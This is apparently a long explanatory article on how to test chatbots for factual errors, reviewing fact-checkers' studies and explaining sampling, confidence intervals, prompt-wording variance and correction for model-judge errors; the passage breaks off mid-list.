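ISD asked each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. Staff annotated by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means that a chatbot should give materially the same answer over time and "when asked in different ways".

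Full Fact calls the overall results mixed. Answers to many questions were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. Some answers presented outdated information as current, and several models described a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied throughout the UK. In a handful of cases, the models were clearly inconsistent. A trade-press article, Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, reports that five models were tested, and its headline is much harsher than these findings support.

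A model could answer all 22 questions correctly and still have a substantial failure rate. If Full Fact had drawn the questions at random from everything people ask, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate after a perfect score would be 1 − 0.05^(1/22), or about 13%.

Asking the 22 questions daily for ten weeks yields 22 × 70 = 1,540 answers per model. If the answers were independent and all correct, the bound would be 0.2%. But they concern the same 22 questions, so the repeats add little. After adjusting for the design effect, the 1,540 answers are equivalent to about 36 independent ones if the intraclass correlation is 0.6, and about 24 if it is 0.9. Since Full Fact chose the questions, even the 13% bound doesn't apply to everyday use.

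Adding more questions reduces sampling error but does not make the selection representative. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on a benchmark of over 22,000 questions about British public services. With that many independent questions, the margin of error on a failure rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. But the questions are synthetic, generated from pages on the government's website, and people may ask about different things or phrase their questions in a much less orderly way. The benchmark can therefore give a very precise failure rate for questions unlike the ones people ask. It can still expose weaknesses: ODI reports extremely high variance in all the models, and found that giving them examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate.

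Daily repeats are better suited to showing whether an error comes and goes. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the model may have sampled different words, the assistant may have found different web pages, or the company may have updated the product. One answer a day is not enough to tell these causes apart. Collecting several answers on the same day would at least show how much the result varies when little else has had time to change.

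*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) used this approach to study which websites AI search services cite. A language model wrote 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins). Sielinski, who works at IQRush, sent them to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited websites and their ranking varied substantially between runs. The cited pages hardly changed, so most of the variation came from the search services. A different answer the next day is therefore weak evidence that the product has changed.

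In one SearchGPT sample on running gear, the website Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% interval 5.5 to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4 to 8%). Sielinski concludes that the difference could be noise. Sielinski wrongly says that the first interval contains all of the second, and two intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. But the conclusion holds, since the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. The study shows that live products vary a great deal in their choice of sources, but it can't show how often this makes them wrong because it did not grade the answers.

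### Questions built around a falsehood

Some testers put a mistake in the question to see whether the assistant will notice. *Which?*, a British consumer organization, asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account with an annual limit of £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT missed the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. The test shows that ChatGPT can fail to correct a user who has the limit wrong, but it provides little information about the answers ChatGPT gives to users who know the limit.

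Which? also asked plain questions, such as "Do I need travel insurance?" ChatGPT answered that it was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, but Which? says this is untrue for travelers who don't need a visa. According to Briefly's *Brits believe the bots even though they spout nonsense*, the test put 40 questions to six chatbots, and Perplexity scored about 71%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI just over 50%.

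Scores like these can be hard to interpret. In a separate test of 15 money questions chosen from search trends, Which? gave each answer up to 20 points each for accuracy and four other qualities. An answer with no points for accuracy could still score 80 out of 100, so a chatbot's average score is not the share of its answers that are right.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, puts each false claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Suppose a chatbot repeats the claim in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 20% to leading ones and 60% to malicious requests. With equal numbers of each, the reported rate is 28%. But if 98% of real users asked neutrally and 1% in each of the other ways, the rate they saw would be below 6%. The separate rates are therefore more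 useful than the average. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains a policy of publishing only combined results for all chatbots, on the grounds that the problem affects the whole industry. Readers cannot use these combined results to choose between products.

Forum AI, which tests chatbots on news topics, uses pairs of prompts slanted in opposite directions. Its *Introducing NewsBench* gives the example of "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". If a chatbot argues with one statement and endorses the other, the tester can detect a bias without deciding which statement is right.

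The age of a false claim matters at least as much as the wording. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about a claim that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran, six days after the claim first appeared online. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. ISD's leading questions used well-known election controversies, and the models agreed with the false claim in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that models do well on such claims because journalists have already debunked them at length, and warn that the result may not hold for new or local claims.

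In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact tested assistants on claims at the stage when they have the least information to draw on. Just before publishing each fact check, a reporter asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In five months the charity listed 39 major errors, such as identifying an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Some entries cover several models, so the list describes 67 wrong answers in total. Neither figure gives a failure rate without the number of answers tested.

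Some models answered wrongly before Full Fact published its fact check and correctly afterwards. Where the new answer cited the fact check, the fact check probably caused the correction. Otherwise the change might have been luck, since a model that gets a question wrong half the time will give a wrong answer and then a right one in a quarter of cases when asked twice.

OpenAI told Full Fact it took the examples seriously, but objected that the charity had used the programming interface (API) instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT. It added that giving the model links to social media posts, rather than the images themselves, affected how to interpret the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website "they were consistently debunked". X did not reply about Grok.

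The objection about the API is fair, since hidden instructions and search tools can differ between the API and the app. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when published fact checks were already available to the assistant. Gemini could handle the claims by then, but it might not have done so on the day they began to spread.

### How the definition of failure sets the rate

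Two other tests from 2026 covered elections. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The British think tank Demos tested another set of products, including the companion chatbot Replika, and found factual errors in 34.1% of answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*.

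| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | Any issue, even a minor one | 81% |
| | At least one significant issue | 45% |
| | A significant factual inaccuracy | 17% |
| ISD, voter questions in English | Anything short of accurate and complete | 29% |
| | Outdated or wrong information | 12% |
| ISD, leading questions in English | No refutation of the false claim | 9% |
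| | Agreement with the false claim | 1% |
| Forum AI, elections | A failure of accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Demos, elections | Factual errors | 34.1% |

The error rate in a single test can change severalfold depending on how an error is defined. The 17% for news combines the journalists' ratings of factual accuracy for the four assistants. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies, at 14% of its answers, and ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%. But 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue of some kind, by far the highest share of the four, because 72% had significant sourcing problems. Someone who mainly wants correct answers could reasonably rank the assistants differently from someone who wants to check the sources.

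The rates would not be comparable even if the tests shared a definition. Three of the tests report factual errors in answers about elections, at rates of 12%, 34.1% and nearly 36%. They used different questions, products and graders, and the percentages don't show how much each difference contributed to the spread. Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error.

A "false claim" rate measures how a chatbot responds to claims the tester already knows to be false. Whether a chatbot passes when it avoids taking a position depends on the scoring rules. In ISD's test, most answers that did not refute a false claim were ambiguous and did not endorse it.

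### What a found error proves

A single wrong answer, correctly graded, proves that the assistant can make that error under the conditions of the test, but it gives little information about how often the error occurs. If a tester picks one question in advance, asks it once and gets a wrong answer, the lower 95% confidence bound on the chance of failure for that question is only 5%.

Even this bound fails when the tester asks many questions and then reports the failures. An assistant with a 1% chance of failing each of 100 questions has a 63% chance of failing at least one, and it is no more likely to fail that question again than any other. The tester should therefore use the first failure only to select the question, then ask it again in fresh conversations and count only the new answers. If all k new answers are wrong, the lower 95% bound on the chance of failure is 0.05^(1/k).

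| New attempts, all wrong | Lower 95% bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 70 | 96% |

Ten repeats thus turn an anecdote into good evidence that most people who ask this question in these words will get a wrong answer, but they don't measure how many people ask it.

A spot check can show that an assistant makes a serious error, which may be all a company needs to know. If one in 10,000 questions to an assistant concerns an unmatched signature on an Arizona ballot, a random sample of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including one. A tester who knows that the deadline for fixing the signature has changed can ask about it immediately. Spot checks let people with specialist knowledge look where an error is likely or would do the most harm, without access to private conversations.

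Spot checks are also cheap and independent, since anyone with a browser can run one and the company that makes the assistant does not choose the questions or mark the answers. Testing the real product by hand takes more work than using an API, but it addresses the companies' main objection to Full Fact's trial. The broadcasters used the consumer versions throughout. ISD used APIs for five of its six models and the consumer version only for Muse Spark, because Meta offered no comparable API.

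Spot checks often find faults specific enough to fix. De la Fuente and colleagues traced many errors to particular, correctable sources, and they advise election officials to look for old pages and documents still live on their websites. The BBC and EBU turned their journalists' findings into a developer toolkit organized by type of error.

However, fixing the reported errors can make the same questions a worse test. Full Fact has published its questions with model answers and plans further assessments over the next year. An assistant that searches the web can now find those answers, just as some chatbots in the earlier trial corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles. A better score on the old questions could mean that the assistant has become more accurate in general, or only that it has found the published answers. Adding new questions on the same subjects in each round would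 help distinguish between these explanations.

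## Audits built on a random sample of questions

A spot check can prove that an assistant makes an error, but estimating how often users encounter it requires a random sample of the questions that the failure rate is meant to cover. Most of the work comes before the assistant answers, because choices the tester makes after seeing the answers can shift the result.

### Stating the target and finding a list

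The tester first writes down the target quantity precisely enough that two people with complete data would compute the same number. For a bank's assistant, "the share of the questions customers typed in November 2026 that the assistant answered with at least one factual error about the bank's products" is precise enough, while "how accurate is the assistant?" is too vague. Under the precise definition, a question that customers asked 500 times counts 500 times, and a missing link does not count as an error. Averaging over customers instead would give a different number, because heavy users would no longer count for more.

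The tester then needs a sampling frame, the list the sample is drawn from. For a deployed assistant, this is ideally the log of real messages, which usually only the operator can see. The frame rarely matches the target exactly because it may lack deleted conversations or messages in some languages. Suppose the log covers 95% of the questions and the failure rate within it is 3%. The rate over all questions could then be anywhere from 2.85%, if the assistant got every missing question right, to 7.85%, if it got them all wrong. A larger sample from the log would not narrow that range. Removing duplicates from the log is a mistake for this target because it gives rare questions as much weight as common ones.

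Many testers generate their questions instead. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for such audits, states that the resulting rate applies only to the conversations the audit is designed to produce, and that a type of situation missing from them cannot affect the rate. More conversations make the estimate of that rate more precise, but a claim about real traffic needs a further argument linking the generated conversations to it. The Open Data Institute's 22,000 synthetic questions about public services have the same limitation.

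The sampling frame also has to reflect how people use the output. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives an extreme example from another field, in which a designer uses a model to predict the results of experiments and picks the candidates it rates highest. Two models failed at almost the same rate in an ordinary audit, 24.7% and 25.2%. In deployment one never failed and the other always did, because the designer relied on their predictions only for the selected candidates. If a company shows customers only the answers that its assistant marks as confident, an audit should sample only from those answers.

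### Drawing the questions

In a simple random sample, a computer draws the questions, and every question in the frame has the same chance of selection. The tester keeps each question as the user wrote it, typos included, along with any earlier turns of the conversation it depends on. The tester can then grade the answers users received, which measures how the assistant did in November, or ask the assistant the questions again, which measures how the current version would do on the same questions. Either way, one answer per question is enough to estimate the failure rate.

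High-stakes questions are often rare. If one in ten questions to the bank concerns fraud, blocked cards or missed mortgage payments, a simple random sample of 600 will contain only about 60 of them. The tester can include more by dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a chosen number of questions from each. This requires sorting the questions before seeing any answers and knowing each group's share of the population.

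A tester who oversamples a group has to correct for it with weights. A sampled question that had a known chance π of being selected stands for 1/π questions in the frame. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) checked an automated analysis of 19,405 publication records from two databases by auditing 1,000 of them, drawn from each database in proportion to its size. Each audited record stood for about 19 records, and since the weights were nearly equal, weighting hardly mattered.

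Weighting matters much more when the sample overrepresents a group that fails often. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) reports an audit of 610 items for false acceptances, in which wrong code passes as correct. Weighting lowered one of its estimates by 4.57 percentage points, because the sample had too many outputs from the weakest models and too few from a group with a lower error rate.

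### A worked example

Suppose the bank's log holds 100,000 questions, 90% of them routine and 10% high-stakes. The tester draws 300 from each group, asks each question once, and finds 6 wrong answers to routine questions and 30 to high-stakes ones. The failure rates are 2% and 10%, so the estimate for the population is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

Each routine question in the sample represents 300 in the log, and each high-stakes question represents about 33. The 36 failures therefore represent about 1,800 wrong answers to routine questions and 1,000 to high-stakes ones, or about 2.8% of the 100,000 total. Without weights, the tester would report 36 failures in 600, or 6%, more than twice the weighted estimate. That figure would be correct only if half of all questions were high-stakes.

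To find the margin of error, the tester multiplies each group's variance by the square of its share:

0.9² × (0.02 × 0.98)/300 + 0.1² × (0.10 × 0.90)/300 ≈ 0.000056.

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.75 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.3%. Nearly 95% of the variance comes from the routine questions, where each failure counts nine times as much as a failure on a high-stakes question.

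The normal approximation behind this interval is doubtful because there are only six routine failures. Combining a Wilson interval for each group gives a safer interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. *CleanScore* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive a bound for stratified audits that is valid at any sample size. For this audit, the inequality gives a margin of ±7.1 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

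The tester should also report the two groups separately. A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 2.8% would not learn that the assistant gets about one in ten high-stakes questions wrong (Wilson interval 7 to 14%). The overall rate also depends on the assumed shares, and would be 3.2% if high-stakes questions made up 15% of the traffic.

How best to divide the 600 questions depends on which rate matters more:

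| Routine / high-stakes questions | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for the high-stakes rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 / 300 (equal) | ±1.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| 540 / 60 (proportional to traffic) | ±1.3 | ±7.6 |
| 485 / 115 (Neyman) | ±1.2 | ±5.5 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It makes each group's sample size proportional to the group's share of the population times the standard deviation of its results. But the tester has to know roughly how often each group fails before running the audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which simulates audits of GPT-5.5 with the answers grouped by confidence, calls its Neyman version an "oracle" because it uses the true variances. In practice, a tester can estimate these variances from a small pilot. *CleanScore* also requires the tester to set the allocation from pilot data, not from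 the audit's results. Adding questions during the audit to whichever group is failing requires different methods.

Some questions can have a higher chance of selection than others, for example when a tester samples more of the answers that look doubtful. A question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection is weighted to represent 10,000 questions, so a single failure there could dominate the estimate. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses a common remedy, the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the sampled questions' weights instead of the known size of the frame. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less erratic.

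### Settling wording, repeats and grading in advance

Questions sampled from real messages already have a wording. If the sampling frame is instead a list of topics, such as the 100 questions in a customer guide, the tester has to supply the wordings and define the target quantity to include the range of wordings the result should cover. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to try several wordings and report the most flattering result. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who submitted ten variants and reported the best one gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale from noise alone.

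The tester must also have the grading rule ready before collecting the answers. It should state which errors count, which sources settle a dispute, and how to treat refusals. In the broadcasters' study, the choice of definition changed the failure rate severalfold. The rule should also cover questions that nobody can grade, because replacing them with easier ones would bias the result. If 12 of the 300 routine questions were ungradable and the other 288 included 6 failures, the tester could report that the sample's failure rate lies between 2% and 6%. Judges make mistakes too, and correcting for these takes a separate calculation.

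The analysis then has to follow the way the tester drew the sample. It is often easier to draw whole conversations than single questions, but an assistant that misunderstands a customer at the start may get every later question wrong. Miller gives a formula for such clusters. If s_i is the score on question i and s̄ the average over all n questions, then

SE² = SE²_ordinary + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

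where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same conversation. When failures tend to occur together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. In the extreme case, where all three questions in each of 100 conversations succeed or fail together, 300 questions are worth only 100.

After the audit, the tester can repeat the questions the assistant failed several times to see which failures are stable. These extra answers help with diagnosis but should not count toward the failure rate, because the tester didn't choose these questions at random.

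### A fixed benchmark and the questions it stands for

An audit that samples questions at random from a log describes a real population of questions. Most published scores come from benchmarks, whose questions nobody drew at random from a list, so it is less clear what a confidence interval around such a score means. Miller (2024) supposes that the questions come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" larger population, which lets evaluators use the usual survey formulas. But that larger population is whatever questions the benchmark resembles. If the benchmark's writers kept only the puzzles that earlier models failed to solve, for example, the score describes performance on puzzles of that kind.

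NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) formalized the distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions ("benchmark accuracy") and accuracy on similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). Estimates of the two can be almost equal and still need different intervals.

The usual confidence interval accounts for both differences in difficulty between questions and inconsistent answers to the same question. This is right for generalized accuracy but makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6 and one answer per question, the interval is about 1.6 times as wide as it should be. The tester can discover this only by asking some of the questions more than once.

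A chart in NIST's *New Report*, which announced AI 800-3, shows that a generalized linear mixed model gives the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy among the methods compared on GPQA Diamond. A simple model of this type uses the same formula as PromptEval, with the assistant's ability in place of the template's effect. It treats question difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution's spread along with the assistants' abilities. An assistant's generalized accuracy is then its average chance of answering correctly over that distribution.

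The extra precision depends on more assumptions. The bell curve may not fit if, for instance, a benchmark includes a group of misprinted questions that no assistant can answer. The simple version also assumes that each question is equally hard for every assistant. NIST acknowledges that its models require more assumptions about the data than simple averages do, but notes that they also offer ways to check some of those assumptions.

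NIST fitted its statistical models to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the labels that the question writers had assigned. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, another of the benchmarks, show why it helps to separate variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, repeated answers to the same question varied less, but accuracy varied more from question to question. Asking each question more times would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, while adding new questions would help more for the table task.

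### Why more questions can make an interval less trustworthy

Messing's framework, which he calls total evaluation error, appeared in April 2026 and reached its eighth version in November. It divides the variance into more parts than NIST's model does, adding the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the judge. For one model at one temperature, and leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, the variance of an average score is

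Q/N + W/V + I/(NV) + E/(NVR).

A tester samples N questions at random, writes each in V wordings, and runs each version R times. Q is the variance between questions. W measures how much the average over all questions changes from one wording to another. I is the interaction between question and wording, which is large when a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others. E is the variation between repeated runs of the same version.

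Adding questions shrinks every term except W/V. A tester who uses a single wording and computes the interval from the scores alone leaves this term out, and the omission matters more as the test grows. Suppose the failure rate is 20% and changing the wording typically shifts the average by one point (a standard deviation of 1):

| Questions, all in one wording | Ordinary 95% margin | Correct margin | How often the ordinary interval contains the true rate |
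|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±8.1 points | 94% |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | 83% |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±2.1 | 53% |

If an audit uses only one wording, the ordinary confidence interval narrows around the failure rate for that wording as the sample of questions grows. That rate may differ from the average over all wordings by about a percentage point.

In Messing's simulation, the ordinary interval's coverage fell from 45% with 20 questions to 5% with 2,000. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not typical values, because Messing adjusted the effects of wording, temperature and judge to be similar in size so that each would be easy to see. Coverage was about 52% when the analysis accounted for wording. Adding several judges raised it to 84%, and adding several temperatures as well raised it to the intended 95%.

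Messing then measured the components in real tests. In the safety test, three judge models classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of their instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. In the ideology test, which was similar, the judges rated how conservative each of 150 answers was. His main result is that ordinary standard errors in these two tests were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals are about two to three times as wide.

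A separate comparison in the supplement averages over all 45 combinations of wording, temperature and model. It gives smaller gaps for the same two tests and includes MMLU, on which Messing ran three models on 200 questions:

| Test | Ordinary standard error too small by | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology, five-point scale | 41% | 49% | 93% |
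| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |

Coverage here means how often the interval contained the average over the whole experiment. It does not show whether that average was right.

In the safety test, the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for under 0.5% of the variance. This figure does not measure how the assistants would respond to reworded questions. The largest source, at 44%, was disagreement between judges about particular answers.

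On MMLU, scoring was automatic and the wordings tested were those of the questions. About half of the variance came from differences between questions. Another 21% came from some questions being harder for one model than for another, and 20% came from differences between repeats. Messing reports 2.7% for the prompt terms, but the overall effects of wording in his detailed breakdown add up to 2.0%. The effects of wording on particular questions account for another 7.6%, but these largely cancel when a tester averages over many questions.

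Those percentages describe the variance of single answers, and they understate how much wording can affect an average score. For a test of 200 questions in one wording, Messing's components imply that the overall effect of wording adds about 0.0029 to the variance of a model's average score, and everything else adds only about 0.0006. The overall effect of wording therefore accounts for over 80% of the variance of the average, though it accounts for only 2% of the variance of a single answer. This explains how the ordinary standard error on MMLU can be 57% too small. Messing calls prompt sensitivity on MMLU negligible, which is reasonable for a single answer but not for the average score on a long test in one wording.

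For two of the three models, however, wording had little effect, so their ordinary intervals were adequate and coverage on MMLU stayed at 93%. Messing estimated the wording component from only five wordings and averaged it over all three models, so it may be far off for any particular assistant. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also long out of date.

### Letting a pilot plan the audit

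The components differ so much between tests that a tester has to measure them. For a basic pilot, Messing suggests 30 questions in three wordings, each asked five times, for a total of 450 answers. The tester then fits a mixed model to estimate Q, W, I and E, and puts the estimates into the formula to compare plans for the full study.

Suppose a pilot gives the values that Messing found on MMLU, which for a single model are roughly Q = 0.101, W = 0.0029, I = 0.011 and E = 0.0285. With a budget of 1,000 answers, the tester could choose among these plans:

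| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, one wording, five repeats | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 questions, one wording, no repeats | 5.5 |
| 100 questions, each in the same ten wordings | 3.7 |
| 200 questions, each in the same five wordings | 3.3 |
| 1,000 questions, each in one of ten wordings chosen at random | 2.1 |
| 1,000 questions, each in a new wording | 1.2 |

With these components, the tester should first use more than one wording and then add questions. Repeats help very little. If W were close to zero, 1,000 questions in one wording would do as well as the last plan.

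The choice also depends on how many questions have reference answers. With 100 such questions, one attempt at each in its own wording gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Five attempts at each, all in new wordings, reduce this to 3.3 but take 500 answers. Finding another 100 questions and making one attempt at each of the 200 would reduce it to 2.7 with only 200 answers.

In the safety test, an estimated 94.2% of answers were safe, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. According to Messing's formula, doubling the number of answers to be judged would cut the variance by 38.7%. Five more repeats would cut it by less than 0.1%, and using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance.

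To see how well a small pilot predicts such results, Messing took a subset of the ideology data with 30 questions and three wordings. A pilot of that size costs about $16 in model calls, compared with $75 for the full study. The subset ranked the sources of variance correctly. Its projection of the total variance was within 5.8% of the full result for one scoring method and 25.5% too low for the other. Since the pilot data were part of the full data, a separate pilot would probably do somewhat worse. A pilot also cannot show whether the sampling frame was right. As Messing points out, a safety test that leaves out a whole type of hazard can still produce a precise score.

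### What generalizability theory adds

Messing's method applies generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed in the 1970s to study how much a test score depends on the particular tasks and examiners. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains it with simulated data in which language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. The data cover four versions of the grading instructions, three models and five runs of each combination.

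The theory summarizes reliability with a coefficient,

signal / (signal + error),

where the signal is the real variation between the learners' requests. A first look at the simulated grades is encouraging, since repeated runs of the same model and prompt agree closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. But that figure takes no account of what would happen with a different prompt or model. When these count as sources of error, the coefficient for a single grade drops to 0.74.

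| Prompts × models × runs | Grades per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four grades from two prompts and two models are much more reliable than five runs of one combination. The size of these gains depends on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, so a real project would need its own pilot.

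Kishore also distinguishes between ranking and measuring a level. A strict prompt that lowers every grade by half a point does not change which request comes first, so the coefficient above ignores it. For decisions that depend on the level, the theory has a second coefficient that counts such shifts as error, and it is only 0.67 for a single grade. An audit that estimates a failure rate measures a level, so it has to count the overall effect of wording. If a tester compares two assistants using the same prompts, any effect common to both cancels out.

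The tester must also decide whether the models are a fixed panel or a sample of the models someone might use. With four prompts and three models, treating the panel as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The grades are the same in both cases, but the higher coefficient applies only to answers from these three models. NIST makes the same distinction for questions when it separates a benchmark's own questions from similar ones.

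A small pilot can give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between prompts. The tutorial's estimate is 0.053, but with only four prompts, its 95% interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996. In Messing's simulations, three wordings were enough to keep the average bias of this component below 4%, but the estimate from any one pilot can still be badly wrong. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings.

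Kishore deliberately built a bias into the data, so that the models gave longer requests higher grades than the human raters did. Only a comparison with the human grades revealed this bias. High reliability did not, because all the models shared the bias under every prompt, and the calculation therefore counted part of it as signal.

### A new wording for each question

The best plan in the table of 1,000 answers uses a new wording for every question. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for benchmarks. Normally every question in a run has the same template, so if a model does badly with that template, its score drops across the whole run. The proposed method instead chooses the solved examples, task description, format and option labels at random for each question, so their effects partly cancel within a single run.

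They checked this by measuring how strongly results on different questions were correlated when the prompt changed. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.12 on HellaSwag and from 0.18 to 0.09 on Winogrande, another common-sense benchmark. The older approach of changing one feature between runs needed about 6.5 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to two points, while the new method needed about three. Only part of this reduction came from randomizing question by question, because changing several features at once also made the scores settle faster on its own.

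Randomization also made rankings more stable. Li and colleagues estimated the chance that the choice of prompt would reverse the order of two models, given the true difference between them. This measure, summarized over a range of differences, fell on all four benchmarks, for example from 0.068 to 0.051 on HellaSwag. The comparisons used four open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

A random sample of real messages provides this variety automatically, since users write in their own words. But if each question appears in only one wording, the tester can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the question or from the phrasing. To find out, the tester can reword a subset of the questions and run both versions several times, as in a pilot, while still calculating the failure rate from the main sample.

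## Errors made in grading the answers

The calculations so far have treated every grade as correct. But the judge sometimes passes a wrong answer or rejects a good one, so an audit's results depend on the judge as well as the assistant. For a judge that marks each answer as pass or fail, sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and specificity is the share of good answers it passes. (Some papers swap the two terms because they count a correct answer as the "positive" result.) A grader that accepts only one exact form of an answer has low specificity, and such graders cause some apparent prompt sensitivity.

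Suppose an assistant fails 5% of the time, and a model judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity grades 10,000 of its answers. The judge rejects 450 of the 500 wrong answers and 475 of the 9,500 good ones, so it reports 925 failures, a rate of 9.25%. The usual 95% confidence interval, 8.7% to 9.8%, excludes the true rate of 5%, and more than half of the rejected answers were good.

Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the developer halves the true failure rate to 2.5%, the observed rate falls only to 7.1%. This judge overstates failure rates below one third and understates those above it. Below one third, good answers are common enough that the judge wrongly fails more good answers than it wrongly passes bad ones.

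### The correction formula

If F is the true failure rate, the observed rate is

observed = F × sensitivity + (1 − F) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in F gives

observed = F × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and therefore

F = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85 = 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

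The tester rarely knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity and has to estimate them from answers that experts have also graded. Small errors in these estimates matter. If the tester puts the specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected failure rate comes out at 6.1%. The interval has to allow for this, and Lee and colleagues use the variance

[O(1 − O)/n + F² × Se(1 − Se)/m_f + (1 − F)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_g] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

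Here O is the observed rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The experts' sample contains m_f failures and m_g good answers.

Suppose experts grade 400 random answers and find 20 failures, of which the judge caught 18. The judge also rejected 19 of the 380 good answers. The corrected failure rate then has a 95% margin of error of ±2.7 points, compared with ±0.7 if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly. About 85% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity (the share of good answers it accepts), which affects the 95% of answers that are good. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly help, since the margin would still be ±2.6 points with an unlimited number.

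The experts' grades of those 400 answers alone give a failure rate of 5% with a margin of ±2.1 points. In this example, the tester would do better to ignore the judge than to use the correction formula. At a failure rate of 5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96% on both before the formula improves on the experts' grades alone. Lee and colleagues checked seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the formula to improve on human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

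### A model grades everything and experts grade a sample

The expert sample contains more information than the correction formula uses. The formula takes from it only the judge's error rates and ignores the share of answers that the experts failed. Prediction-powered inference uses that share as well. In its simplest form:

1. The model judge grades every answer, say 10,400.
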